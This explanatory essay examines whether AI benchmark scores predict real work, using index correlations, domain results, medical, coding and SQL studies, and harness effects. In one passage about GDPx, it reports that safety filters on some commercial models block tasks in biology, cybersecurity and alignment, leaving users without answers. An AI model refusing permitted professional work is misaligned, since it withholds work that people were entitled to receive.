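Burnham read this as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps also bad at mathematics. A colleague said it was simply Claude. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents.

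Two models can have the same general capability but differ in the Claudiness component. The model with more Claudiness would probably be better at operating office software, and the other at interpreting diagrams. A buyer who needs either skill would learn more from one relevant benchmark than from an average of all benchmarks. The component was only borderline significant and the models analyzed are now old, so it is better evidence that such differences exist than of how today's models compare.

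### The odds of picking the better model

A correlation can be turned into something a buyer can use, the probability that the model ahead on an index is also ahead on the buyer's task. Suppose that models' scores on both follow bell curves and have a joint *bivariate normal* distribution, which means that the relationship between them is a straight line with even scatter around it. If r is their correlation and someone picks two models at random, the one with the higher index score is also better at the task with probability

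1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where arcsin is measured in radians. The formula gives 50% when r is 0 and 100% when r is 1. For bell-shaped scores, Epoch's median rank correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.75. The arcsine of 0.75 is 0.848, and dividing by π gives 0.27, so the probability is 77%. Someone who always chose the higher-ranked of two models would pick the worse one for the task nearly a quarter of the time.

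This assumes that the two models could come from anywhere in Epoch's data, but people rarely choose between models released years apart. Epoch AI points out that such models rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, so a benchmark with a long history shows high correlations with others. One such benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

Statisticians call this problem *range restriction*. One way to see how it works is to split a model's task score into a part that follows the index and a part that does not:

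task score = r × index score + √(1 − r²) × e

Here both scores are in standard deviations from the average, and e stands for everything the index misses. Among models that are close together on the index, the first part varies less, while the second varies as much as before. If the candidates' spread on the index is a fraction u of the full spread, the correlation among them is

r′ = r × u / √(r² × u² + 1 − r²)

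With r = 0.75 and u = 1/3, the numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is √(0.0625 + 0.4375) ≈ 0.707, so r′ is about 0.35. The probability of picking the better model falls from 77% to about 62%.

Nobody knows r for the insurer's letters, so the next table applies the same formulas to other correlations Epoch found between its Capabilities Index and individual benchmarks, again converted from rank correlations.

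| Rank correlation with the index | All models | Candidates spanning a third of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 (the lowest for any benchmark) | 66% | 56% |
| 0.73 (the median between two benchmarks) | 77% | 62% |
| 0.90 (the median between a benchmark and the index) | 86% | 70% |
| 0.96 (the highest for any benchmark) | 91% | 78% |

The correlations with the index are inflated, because Epoch uses each of these benchmarks to calculate the index. An index should still predict a new task somewhat better than a single benchmark does, since the peculiarities of its many components partly cancel out. But a company's own task may have less in common with the benchmarks than they have with one another. Given these opposing considerations, a correlation of 0.75 is only a reasonable guess.

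The size of a model's lead matters as well. According to Epoch AI, its index stood at 136.6 in September 2024 for OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the first reasoning models, and the leading score has since risen by about 14 points a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the top score at 169 in October 2026. If models were spread evenly over those 32 points, the standard deviation would be 9.3 points. A model with a lead of d standard deviations is then better at the task with probability

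Φ(r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. With r at 0.75, the results are as follows.

| Lead on the index | Roughly equivalent to | Probability of being better at the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Less than a month of progress | 53% |
| 3 points | Two and a half months | 60% |
| 7 points | Six months | 73% |
| 14 points | A year | 89% |

Mantell and Stewart's top five models in October all fall within the second row. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each had 169 points, GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each had 166. Even those gaps may not be real, since the 90% confidence interval for o1-mini's score is five points wide.

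Models with similar index scores can also differ substantially on the task. Under the same assumptions, the difference in task performance between two models with identical index scores has a standard deviation as large as the average improvement from ten months of progress. Part of that difference would be due to chance in the tests, but the rest would be real, and a buyer could benefit by finding out which model is better at the task.

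Actual scores do not follow these assumptions exactly. Scores on a saturated benchmark bunch together near the top, and the scatter around the line may be larger or smaller among new models than among old ones. The percentages are therefore rough, but the contrast between a year's lead and a month's would remain even if the assumptions changed considerably.

### Variation that an average hides

Similar overall scores can hide differences in particular subjects. GPT-6 Astra narrowly led Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index but did not lead in software engineering. Lee also reported a mathematics index of 170 for Astra, a record at the time and six points above its software engineering index. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about five months of progress.

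An upgrade can also make one part of a job worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase's long business projects. Astra met more of the scoring criteria and did better analysis, but Sol still had the highest rating of any model for presentation quality. A consultancy that mainly wanted well-designed slides would have lost presentation quality by switching.

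GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, but describes Astra as bad at software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranks sixth overall with 10.1% but first in biology.

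Kan and colleagues attribute Neon's result in biology mostly to refusals. Safety filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models block some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, so the team also publishes a ranking without these three domains. The full ranking may be more useful to a biology laboratory, which can't use a blocked answer however capable the model is, while the narrower ranking may be more useful to a law firm that doesn't need answers about biology.

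The domain results on GDPx are less certain than the overall ones. The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, or about 19 per domain, so two more successes would raise a model's score in a domain by about 11 points if each task were simply passed or failed. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain in *GDPx* that they chose the domains in which the most capable models would be worth the most money. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, so the benchmark does not cover the insurer's domain.

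Models can change rank from one task to another even within one medical speciality. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 13 tasks, including writing admission records, planning treatment, reading electrocardiograms and talking to patients. The 2,263 items came from the records of a hospital in Shanghai, and 16 heart specialists wrote the reference answers.

| Model | Average over 13 tasks | Tasks on which it came first |
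|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.55 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.95 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 59.72 | 4 |

Grok 4.3 led two of the remaining tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash led one. GPT-5.4 had the best average in each of Li and colleagues' three task groups, but at least one other model beat it on seven of the 13 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall but did not lead any task. A hospital that needed a model for a single task would have had about an even chance of choosing the best one by picking the overall winner, compared with a one-in-seven chance by picking one of the seven models at random.

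Some of these first places may be due to luck, since the leading models were close and each task had only about 174 items on average. Average scores varied much more between tasks than between models. The seven models averaged 86 on summarising test reports and 17 on reading electrocardiograms. On the five-option ethics questions, they averaged 17%, below the 20% that guessing would give. An overall score of about 60 therefore poorly describes how any of these models would do on most of the tasks.

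### A direct test of predictive validity

The correlations so far are all between benchmarks. *Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts performance on the work it is meant to stand for, and measuring it requires results on tasks outside the benchmark. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured it for four well-known multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense. WinoGrande's questions are about what an ambiguous word refers to, HellaSwag's about how an everyday scene continues, Social IQA's about people's behaviour, and Physical IQA's about the use of objects. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families on these benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge.

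The four benchmarks agreed closely, with an average correlation of about 0.92, higher than the median in Epoch's data. A reader might reasonably have concluded that they measured one broad ability and that any of them could serve as a guide to performance on related tasks.

The benchmarks predicted performance well on only a few of the tasks. WinoGrande scores correlated at 0.88 with scores on a test of whether models can follow a character's mistaken beliefs. For several other tasks, Gevers and Daelemans found no reliable positive correlation with any benchmark, and on one measure the models with higher benchmark scores were worse at recognising what a sentence implies. The three best models on a benchmark were seldom the three best on a task. Gevers and Daelemans measured the overlap by dividing the number of models on both lists by the number on at least one. The average never exceeded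 0.25, which is little more than one shared model out of three. Picking three models at random would give about 0.08.

A model's rank differed by six places on average between a benchmark and a task. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by 7.7 places on average, so for many of these tasks the benchmark ranking was only slightly better than a random one.

Gevers and Daelemans then asked whether a buyer could learn anything from the commonsense scores beyond what they could work out from a model's size and its results on three unrelated benchmarks of grammar, science and mathematics. They fitted a formula on five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth, repeating this for each family in turn.

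| Task | What the model must judge | Items | Did commonsense scores help predict a new family's results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone mistakenly believes | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Whether a sequence of physical events makes sense | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Yes, but less |
| TimeDial | Which time or duration fits a conversation | 60 | On accuracy only |
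| Implicature | What a sentence implies without stating it | 121 | On one of two scoring measures |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | On one of two scoring measures |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |
| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | No |

For False Beliefs and TRIP, the predictions accounted for 48% and 45% of the variance in accuracy between models. Without the commonsense scores, the formula did worse than guessing the average for False Beliefs and accounted for only 4% of the variance for TRIP. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks are the closest to the benchmarks because they also require picking the option consistent with a described situation. Accuracy was harder to predict for the tasks that depended on a speaker's intentions.

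Benchmarks and tasks from the same area, such as social reasoning, correlated less overall than those from different areas, so a benchmark's name did not help in deciding which to trust. Revised versions of the four benchmarks, with flawed items removed or questions reworded, mostly ranked the models the same way as the originals and predicted task results no better. The reworded WinoGrande, which Gevers and Daelemans had helped produce in earlier work, had a correlation of 0.35 with results on False Beliefs, much lower than the original's.

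The models in this study have between 1 and 72 billion parameters and belong to older generations, so the results may not hold for current ones. Some of the tasks are also very short. CEI has only 31 items, so chance alone could hide a real relationship. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Implicature and Presupposition, which have well over 100 items each. The eight tasks also used the same scoring method as the benchmarks, in which the model rates the probability of each option. Actual work rarely comes as a list of options, so the benchmarks probably predict performance on it less well than they predicted performance on these tasks.

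### One deep ability or many separate ones

Whether a general factor helps predict how well a model writes the insurer's letters depends on why the factor exists. Epoch AI published two explanations by Burnham, each deliberately extreme. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many independent abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

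Suppose that three successive releases score 50, 60 and 70 in mathematics, and exactly the same in coding and in law. These scores could come from one ability that rose by ten points each time, or from three teams that each worked on one subject and made equal progress. In both cases every correlation is perfect and the first principal component captures all the variance, so no further analysis of the nine scores could reveal which explanation is true. For the insurer, the third release should also be the best at sorting letters in the deep world, but in the contingent world it will be better only if some team worked on something similar.

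There are precedents for both narrow and general ability in AI. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, although they should have if one ability governed both. Developers' spending on specialised training environments also suggests a contingent world, since they would have less reason to buy separate environments for each industry if general improvement were enough. Burnham considers neither point conclusive, because developers might buy specialised data and find that training on it also helps elsewhere. In the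 transfer experiments described earlier, training in one environment usually helped a little in others and sometimes did harm, which fits neither extreme.

Model size is a third candidate for what benchmarks have in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and found a dominant factor that appeared to stand mostly for the number of parameters. Psychologists use the same kind of analysis on people's test scores, but people have no parameter count to look up. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size contributes to several distinct capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than a method based on principal components.

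If model size explains much of the agreement among benchmarks, the general factor should be least useful for choosing between models of similar size, as many buyers must. This matches the range-restriction calculation. An effect of size wouldn't settle Burnham's question, because a larger model might be better at everything because it is stronger in one general ability or in many separate ones.

The practical difference between the two worlds may shrink if developers keep spending. Burnham sees no limit in principle to how many kinds of task they can include in training. Even in the contingent world, a model trained on enough of them would look general to nearly all its users. Improvement would then continue only as long as developers could pay for it, and tasks nobody had thought to include, such as those involving an insurer's private codes, would be the last to benefit.

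### A test on an obscure board game

Burnham proposed testing the two explanations with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual, to see whether scores on it rise with the general factor. But outsiders can't see the training data, so they don't know what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the unusual tests people hear about may not be typical.

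Epoch AI has since built a benchmark that comes close. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play a little-known board game in which a player explores a wilderness by managing a deck of cards. Models get the rulebook, a way to look up cards and a place to keep notes. They play the opening part of the game ten times. It has 21 objectives, and the better of the last two attempts counts. One attempt takes a person two to four hours.

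Results from July 2026 supported the contingent view. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that the best models of the time stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives, even over 30 attempts. Damage in the game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to damage, random play lost 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. Advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives to the models' results. Epoch concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

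That conclusion is now out of date. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly in over half its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, a tactic the best human player had also found. Epoch then banned the card because it wanted to measure skill at the whole game. Under the new rules, leading models still do better on average than the median player in a trial with 13 people, and they occasionally match the best player.

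Models have also begun to improve with practice. By October, in one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts. The comparison with humans is approximate because Epoch can make a model start afresh with only two attempts, but has to compare people's last two attempts with their first two.

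Models have made similar progress on other unfamiliar games. Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game, came out this year, so models have had less chance to train on writing about it than about the original. Astra won 35% of its games at the hardest setting, according to Mantell and Stewart, compared with about 95% for top human players. The original's hardest setting is more difficult, and Astra won 17% of its games there. Still, the 35% win rate on the sequel would be hard to explain if models could only repeat strategies from their training data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve levels in another set of unfamiliar environments.

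This progress is expected in the deep world but also possible in the contingent one. Epoch had noted in July that focused training could plausibly improve scores on the game. Developers could have achieved this without training on Earthborne Rangers, since practice at other card games or at keeping notes over long tasks might have been enough. The results do rule out the strong claim that rising headline scores bring no improvement on obscure tasks.

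Rankings on such a task still depend on details that no index covers. When a model's record of the game grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Lowering the length limit reduced Claude Fable 5's score by about 12 percentage points and raised GPT-5.5's by about 13. An outside firm, Generality Labs, audited the July version and called the game extremely well constructed, but thought the way models had to store what they learned limited their performance.

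Like the board game, the insurer's codes are new to models, which must work from written rules. If a model can now learn from its own attempts, it might also learn from the clerk's corrections, for example by noting that a letter about a damp ceiling usually belongs under the code for a leak from above. But the game signals when an objective is complete, whereas the insurer's model would get feedback on a mistake only if someone checked the letter.

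## How benchmark tasks differ from the same tasks at work

Many benchmarks contain tasks that people also do at work, such as fixing bugs, diagnosing patients and querying databases. But test makers usually tidy the inputs, supply the necessary information and choose tasks that a program can grade. They also run the model in software that a practitioner may not use. A model's score can therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on the same kind of task at work. Researchers have measured several of these differences by testing the same models on both versions of a task.

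### How test makers choose what to measure

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports the claim people base on it. If people take a high score on medical exam questions to mean that a model can diagnose patients, the test has construct validity only to the extent that high-scoring models diagnose patients well.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

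| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Giving evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Choosing items at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Choosing at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Comparing results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

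Even where a paper defined what it measured, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Researchers disagree, for instance, about what makes a model harmless.

Items that are easy to obtain can be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns of *construct underrepresentation*, where a test leaves out relevant parts of the ability it is supposed to measure. A benchmark of insurance work could easily have this fault, because policy documents are public and claim letters are confidential.

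The review covers academic papers from 2018 to 2024, so it leaves out newer commercial tests such as AA-Briefcase. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. A benchmark without evidence of construct validity may still be a good guide to real work, but for nearly half of these benchmarks, the papers gave a buyer no evidence either way.

### Cleaned inputs

MedQA is a widely used benchmark of questions from the American medical licensing exam. Each question summarises a patient's case in a paragraph and offers several answers. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) matched each question to ten patient records from a large academic medical centre. In each record, a doctor's assessment and plan included the diagnosis or drug that correctly answered the question. The researchers tested seven models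 on both the exam questions and the patient records.

| Model | Accuracy on exam questions | Accuracy on patient records | Accuracy on records matched to questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Average of all seven | 61% | 36% | 45% |

A correct exam answer raised the average accuracy on the matching records only from 36% to 45%. If the exam measured the knowledge that doctors use, a model that answered a question correctly should nearly always have got the matching records right. The models also ranked differently, with Llama 3 second to last on the exam and first on the records.

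Alaa and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the drop. Real notes contain many details irrelevant to the decision, while exam writers include only what a candidate needs. The exam also offers a list of answers, and every model's accuracy fell when the list was longer. GPT-4 often gave no answer for the real notes, so its 28% partly reflects missing answers rather than wrong diagnoses. Two patients with the same diagnosis can also differ greatly in how hard they are to diagnose. The models are now old and the percentages would be different today, but the study's design is still a good way to check an exam benchmark.

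The medical comparison changes several things at once, whereas *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of how people word a request. It first compared 718 real requests to coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. About 88% of the real requests stated the problem and little else, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. It then used a language model to rewrite 381 benchmark tasks in the style of real requests, without changing the underlying task or the reference solution.

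After the rewriting, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of them, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was about 9 points on bug fixes and 4 on requests for new features.

Kim and colleagues also added and removed each kind of information separately. Saying what the software should do raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and giving the reason for a new feature raised success by up to 7 points, but users seldom include either. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference, and casual language had only small effects. If the same is true of claim letters, bad spelling should hurt a model's performance less than a missing fact, such as where the water came from.

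The 6.4-point drop may overstate what developers experience, because the study used only the first message of each session. Developers can correct a misunderstanding in later messages.

Wording can matter much more when the original phrasing reveals the answer. In *Agentic Jackal* (2026), models had one attempt at writing each search query for the Jira issue tracker. They got over 90% right when the request closely followed the wording of the correct query, but less than 30% when the request was paraphrased.

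### Context supplied in full

A test maker also decides how much a model has to find out for itself. Database benchmarks show how large the effect can be. In *text-to-SQL* tasks, a model translates a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for databases. The original Spider benchmark, from 2018, has small databases with clearly defined questions. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *Spider 2.0*, from the kinds of databases that companies use. They ran the same methods on both benchmarks and on BIRD, an intermediate one.

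| | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average columns per database | 27 | 54 | 804 |
| Average length of the reference query, in words | 19 | 31 | 145 |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o with a method called DAIL-SQL | 86.6% | 57.4% | 5.7% |

DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o scored 2.2% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version whose databases are all on the commercial platform Snowflake. By May 2026, the top system on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site had reached 90.3%. The strongest systems can now handle large databases and long queries, at least on this benchmark. But the organisers published the expected answers in December 2024 so that teams could test their own systems, and teams have had a long time to adapt to these particular databases.

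Companies also have rules that no public document contains, such as which months count as the financial year. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built a test around such rules from 1,066 real business questions and varied how much information the model received. In the first condition, the model received only the question and a description of the database. The second condition added a document explaining the company's terms and rules. The third replaced that document with short extracts that experts had selected as the relevant rules. Human experts answered a sample of 212 questions under the same conditions.

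| Information supplied | Claude Code, all questions | Claude Code, sample | Human experts, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Question and full document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Question and relevant rules | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran here on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the best overall score of the eight systems in every condition. The documents averaged only a few thousand words, which such models can easily read at once, yet Claude Code's accuracy rose by 5.5 points when the relevant rules were picked out for it. A benchmark that supplies exactly the necessary facts therefore overstates how well a model would do in an office where it had to find them.

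Claude Code still got nearly four in five questions wrong when it had the relevant rules, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. The rules raised the experts' score by 50.5 points and Claude Code's by 14.2. The correct queries were long, and Claude Code did much worse on questions that needed longer ones. With the relevant rules, it correctly answered 33.8% of the questions needing the shortest queries and 10.4% of those needing the longest. Newer models would presumably be better at both finding the rules and writing the queries.

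The insurer's task is closer to the third condition, since all 60 definitions fit in a prompt, and choosing a code is much simpler than writing a 400-token query. The second condition would be the better comparison if the insurer uploaded its whole claims manual and left the model to find the definitions.

*BEAVER* (2024) introduced another test, drawn from private data warehouses, because public benchmarks lacked the conventions found there. For example, a model may have to discover that a building's everyday name corresponds to the number 32. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6.3% of a sample of 300 BEAVER questions correctly, and 9.0% after the researchers improved the background material in its prompt. The paper treats this difference of eight questions as only suggestive. The same model scored 82.6% on Spider 2.0-Snow in a system built by the payments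 company Paytm. The two results differ in more than the databases, because on BEAVER the model had to write each query in one attempt, without exploring the database first.

### Answers a machine can grade

SWE-bench uses automated tests to grade bug fixes, but at work a person usually decides whether to accept one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, compares the two standards. METR had four people who maintain three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. The fixes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

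Because reviewers can be inconsistent, the maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted received an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still 24 points lower on average than their scores under the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

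Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A newer model could therefore do much better on the tests without getting many more fixes accepted. Maintainers accepted barely more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, even though Opus 4 wrote working fixes with poor code quality for many problems on which the older model had failed the tests. METR also found that scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly under the maintainers' standard than on the tests. It considers this weak evidence because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that had led the field on release.

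METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a fix after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But a manager who took a score of 60% to mean that a model would resolve 60% of the team's bugs would have expected far too much.

Automatic marking can also be too harsh. A text-to-SQL benchmark usually compares the result of the model's query with that of a reference query, and the reference query can be wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the 498 BIRD questions they checked and 62.8% of the 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. Some questions were ambiguous, and others had a reference query that didn't answer them. One question was about pupils in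 grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counted kindergarten.

To measure the effect, the researchers corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and reran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% accuracy and from seventh place to first. Other systems lost accuracy, and some moved by as many as nine places. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was 0.32, which was not statistically significant with only 16 systems. A company that chose a system from the original ranking might have done little better than choosing at random.

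The organisers of Spider 2.0 updated their reference queries after the period that Jin and Zhu examined, so its current scores may be more reliable. But corrections alone can't remove the problem. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many of the tasks have several valid queries that give different correct results, and that the organisers have had to keep updating the program that marks the answers.

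The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified have a similar cause, since programmers wrote them to check one particular change. But when METR had maintainers review fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, it found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem. OpenAI's higher count came mainly from tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are likely to be more common among those tasks. So overly strict tests probably have little effect on most scores in the middle of the range and a large effect near the top.

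### A public standard in place of a local one

The maintainers who objected to a model's style were applying their own project's standards. Every workplace has standards like these, and facts that everyone there is expected to know. Benchmarks have to leave most of this out because their makers want questions that people anywhere can answer in the same way.

For example, developers often test a model's Swedish or Estonian by translating MMLU's English exam questions into those languages. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared machine-translated MMLU questions with seven tests that people had written in Swedish, Estonian, Danish, Norwegian or Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on each pair of tests and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The table shows the five largest tests.

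| Test written in the language | Content | Kendall's tau | Models in the top five on both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | A broadcaster's quizzes on Norwegian culture, geography and news | 0.85 | 4 |
| DanishCitizenTest (Danish) | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 3 |
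| SwedishFacts (Swedish) | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.89 means the two tests rank about 95% of model pairs in the same order. With a tau of 0.51, the figure is about 75%.

The same translated MMLU questions were thus an excellent guide to one Swedish test but a mediocre guide to another. Translating a question doesn't change its subject, so a question about American law is still about American law in Swedish, and translation adds no questions about Swedish politicians. The translated questions require Swedish and general knowledge, which is roughly what a university entrance exam requires. SwedishFacts also requires facts that are rare outside Swedish sources, which a model may have seen too seldom in training to learn.

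As with the correlations between other benchmarks, part of the agreement is due to the wide range of model sizes, from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's score on the native test from its size and its reading comprehension in the language, then checked whether adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variance between models for Skolprov but only 0.9% for the Danish citizenship exam, and it made no statistically significant difference for SwedishFacts.

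A general benchmark can still help predict results on local content, since translated MMLU improved the predictions for the Norwegian quizzes. SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so its low agreement may be partly due to its format. The study covered only five languages from one part of Europe.

A Swedish insurer might reasonably use a translated benchmark to rule out models that read Swedish poorly. The insurer would learn much less about whether a model gives the correct rules on who pays for a leak in a Swedish housing cooperative, and nothing about whether it uses the insurer's own codes correctly.

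### A different harness

A test of a model also tests its *harness*, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and retries. One harness may take the model's first answer to a question, while another may let it search files, run its code, read the error messages and try again.

*EntSQL* compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the same questions, first when it couldn't run its queries and then inside Claude Code, where it could test and revise them.

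| Information supplied | Sonnet 4.6, single answer | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.9% | 6.8% | 0.9 points |
| Question and full document | 11.6% | 15.9% | 4.3 |
| Question and relevant rules | 17.6% | 21.4% | 3.8 |

The harness helped little when the model lacked the company's rules, perhaps because running a query reveals a typing error but not a misunderstanding of what counts as revenue. When given the document, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code also beat the larger Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 13.3% with a single answer. In this case, a buyer could have gained more from a better harness than from a more capable model.

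The gaps on the Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard are much wider. XLANG Lab lists DeepSeek-R1 at 10.6%, 54.8% and 63.8% in three harnesses, and Claude 4 Sonnet at 25.8%, 38.4% and 61.4%, also in three. Two other models appear in the same pair of harnesses, and the model that scores higher in one scores lower in the other.

| Model | In Spider-Agent | In ReFoRCE |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.3% |
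| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Anyone choosing a model from the Spider-Agent results would have picked o1-preview, which was the weaker of the two in ReFoRCE. Teams submitted these entries at different times, not as part of a controlled experiment, so the harnesses may have improved between entries. Teams also designed some harnesses for this benchmark, and those might help less elsewhere. Even so, scores differ far more between harnesses than they usually do between leading models.

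A harness at work may contain much more than a benchmark's. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) lists instruction files, internal documentation and a dozen extensions that divide the model's attention. It argues that a model that does well in a simple harness may choose badly among many tools, and that a lower-scoring model may cope better. The article gives no measurements for this, but the results above make it plausible. The insurer's harness might look up the customer's policy, attach the 60 definitions and reject any answer that is not a valid code. These steps would affect how many letters reach the right team but not the model's published score.

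### Why test makers simplify tasks

Test makers knowingly keep their tasks simpler than real work, for good reasons. A program can mark all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for every new model, while METR had to pay four maintainers to cover 95 of them. A program also gives the same mark every time, whereas maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, as their rejection of a third of the accepted human fixes shows. A standard harness makes results comparable. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that the benchmark's organisers ran the current models themselves in their own small agent. Differences in score therefore come from the models and chance, not from how much work each developer put into its harness.

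Alaa and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks but expect benchmarking to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models, because measuring a model's usefulness to doctors means installing it in a hospital, which few researchers can do. They propose that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the resulting validity scores, so that no patient data leaves the hospital.

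Simplifying a task also doesn't necessarily make it easier. Lei and colleagues created the lite and Snow versions of Spider 2.0 to make comparisons simpler, but they note that methods which only turn text into a query get less information than an agent because they can't see what happens when the query runs. On the lite version, GPT-4o scored 5.7% with DAIL-SQL and 13.2% in an agent that could explore the database, as an analyst at work normally could.

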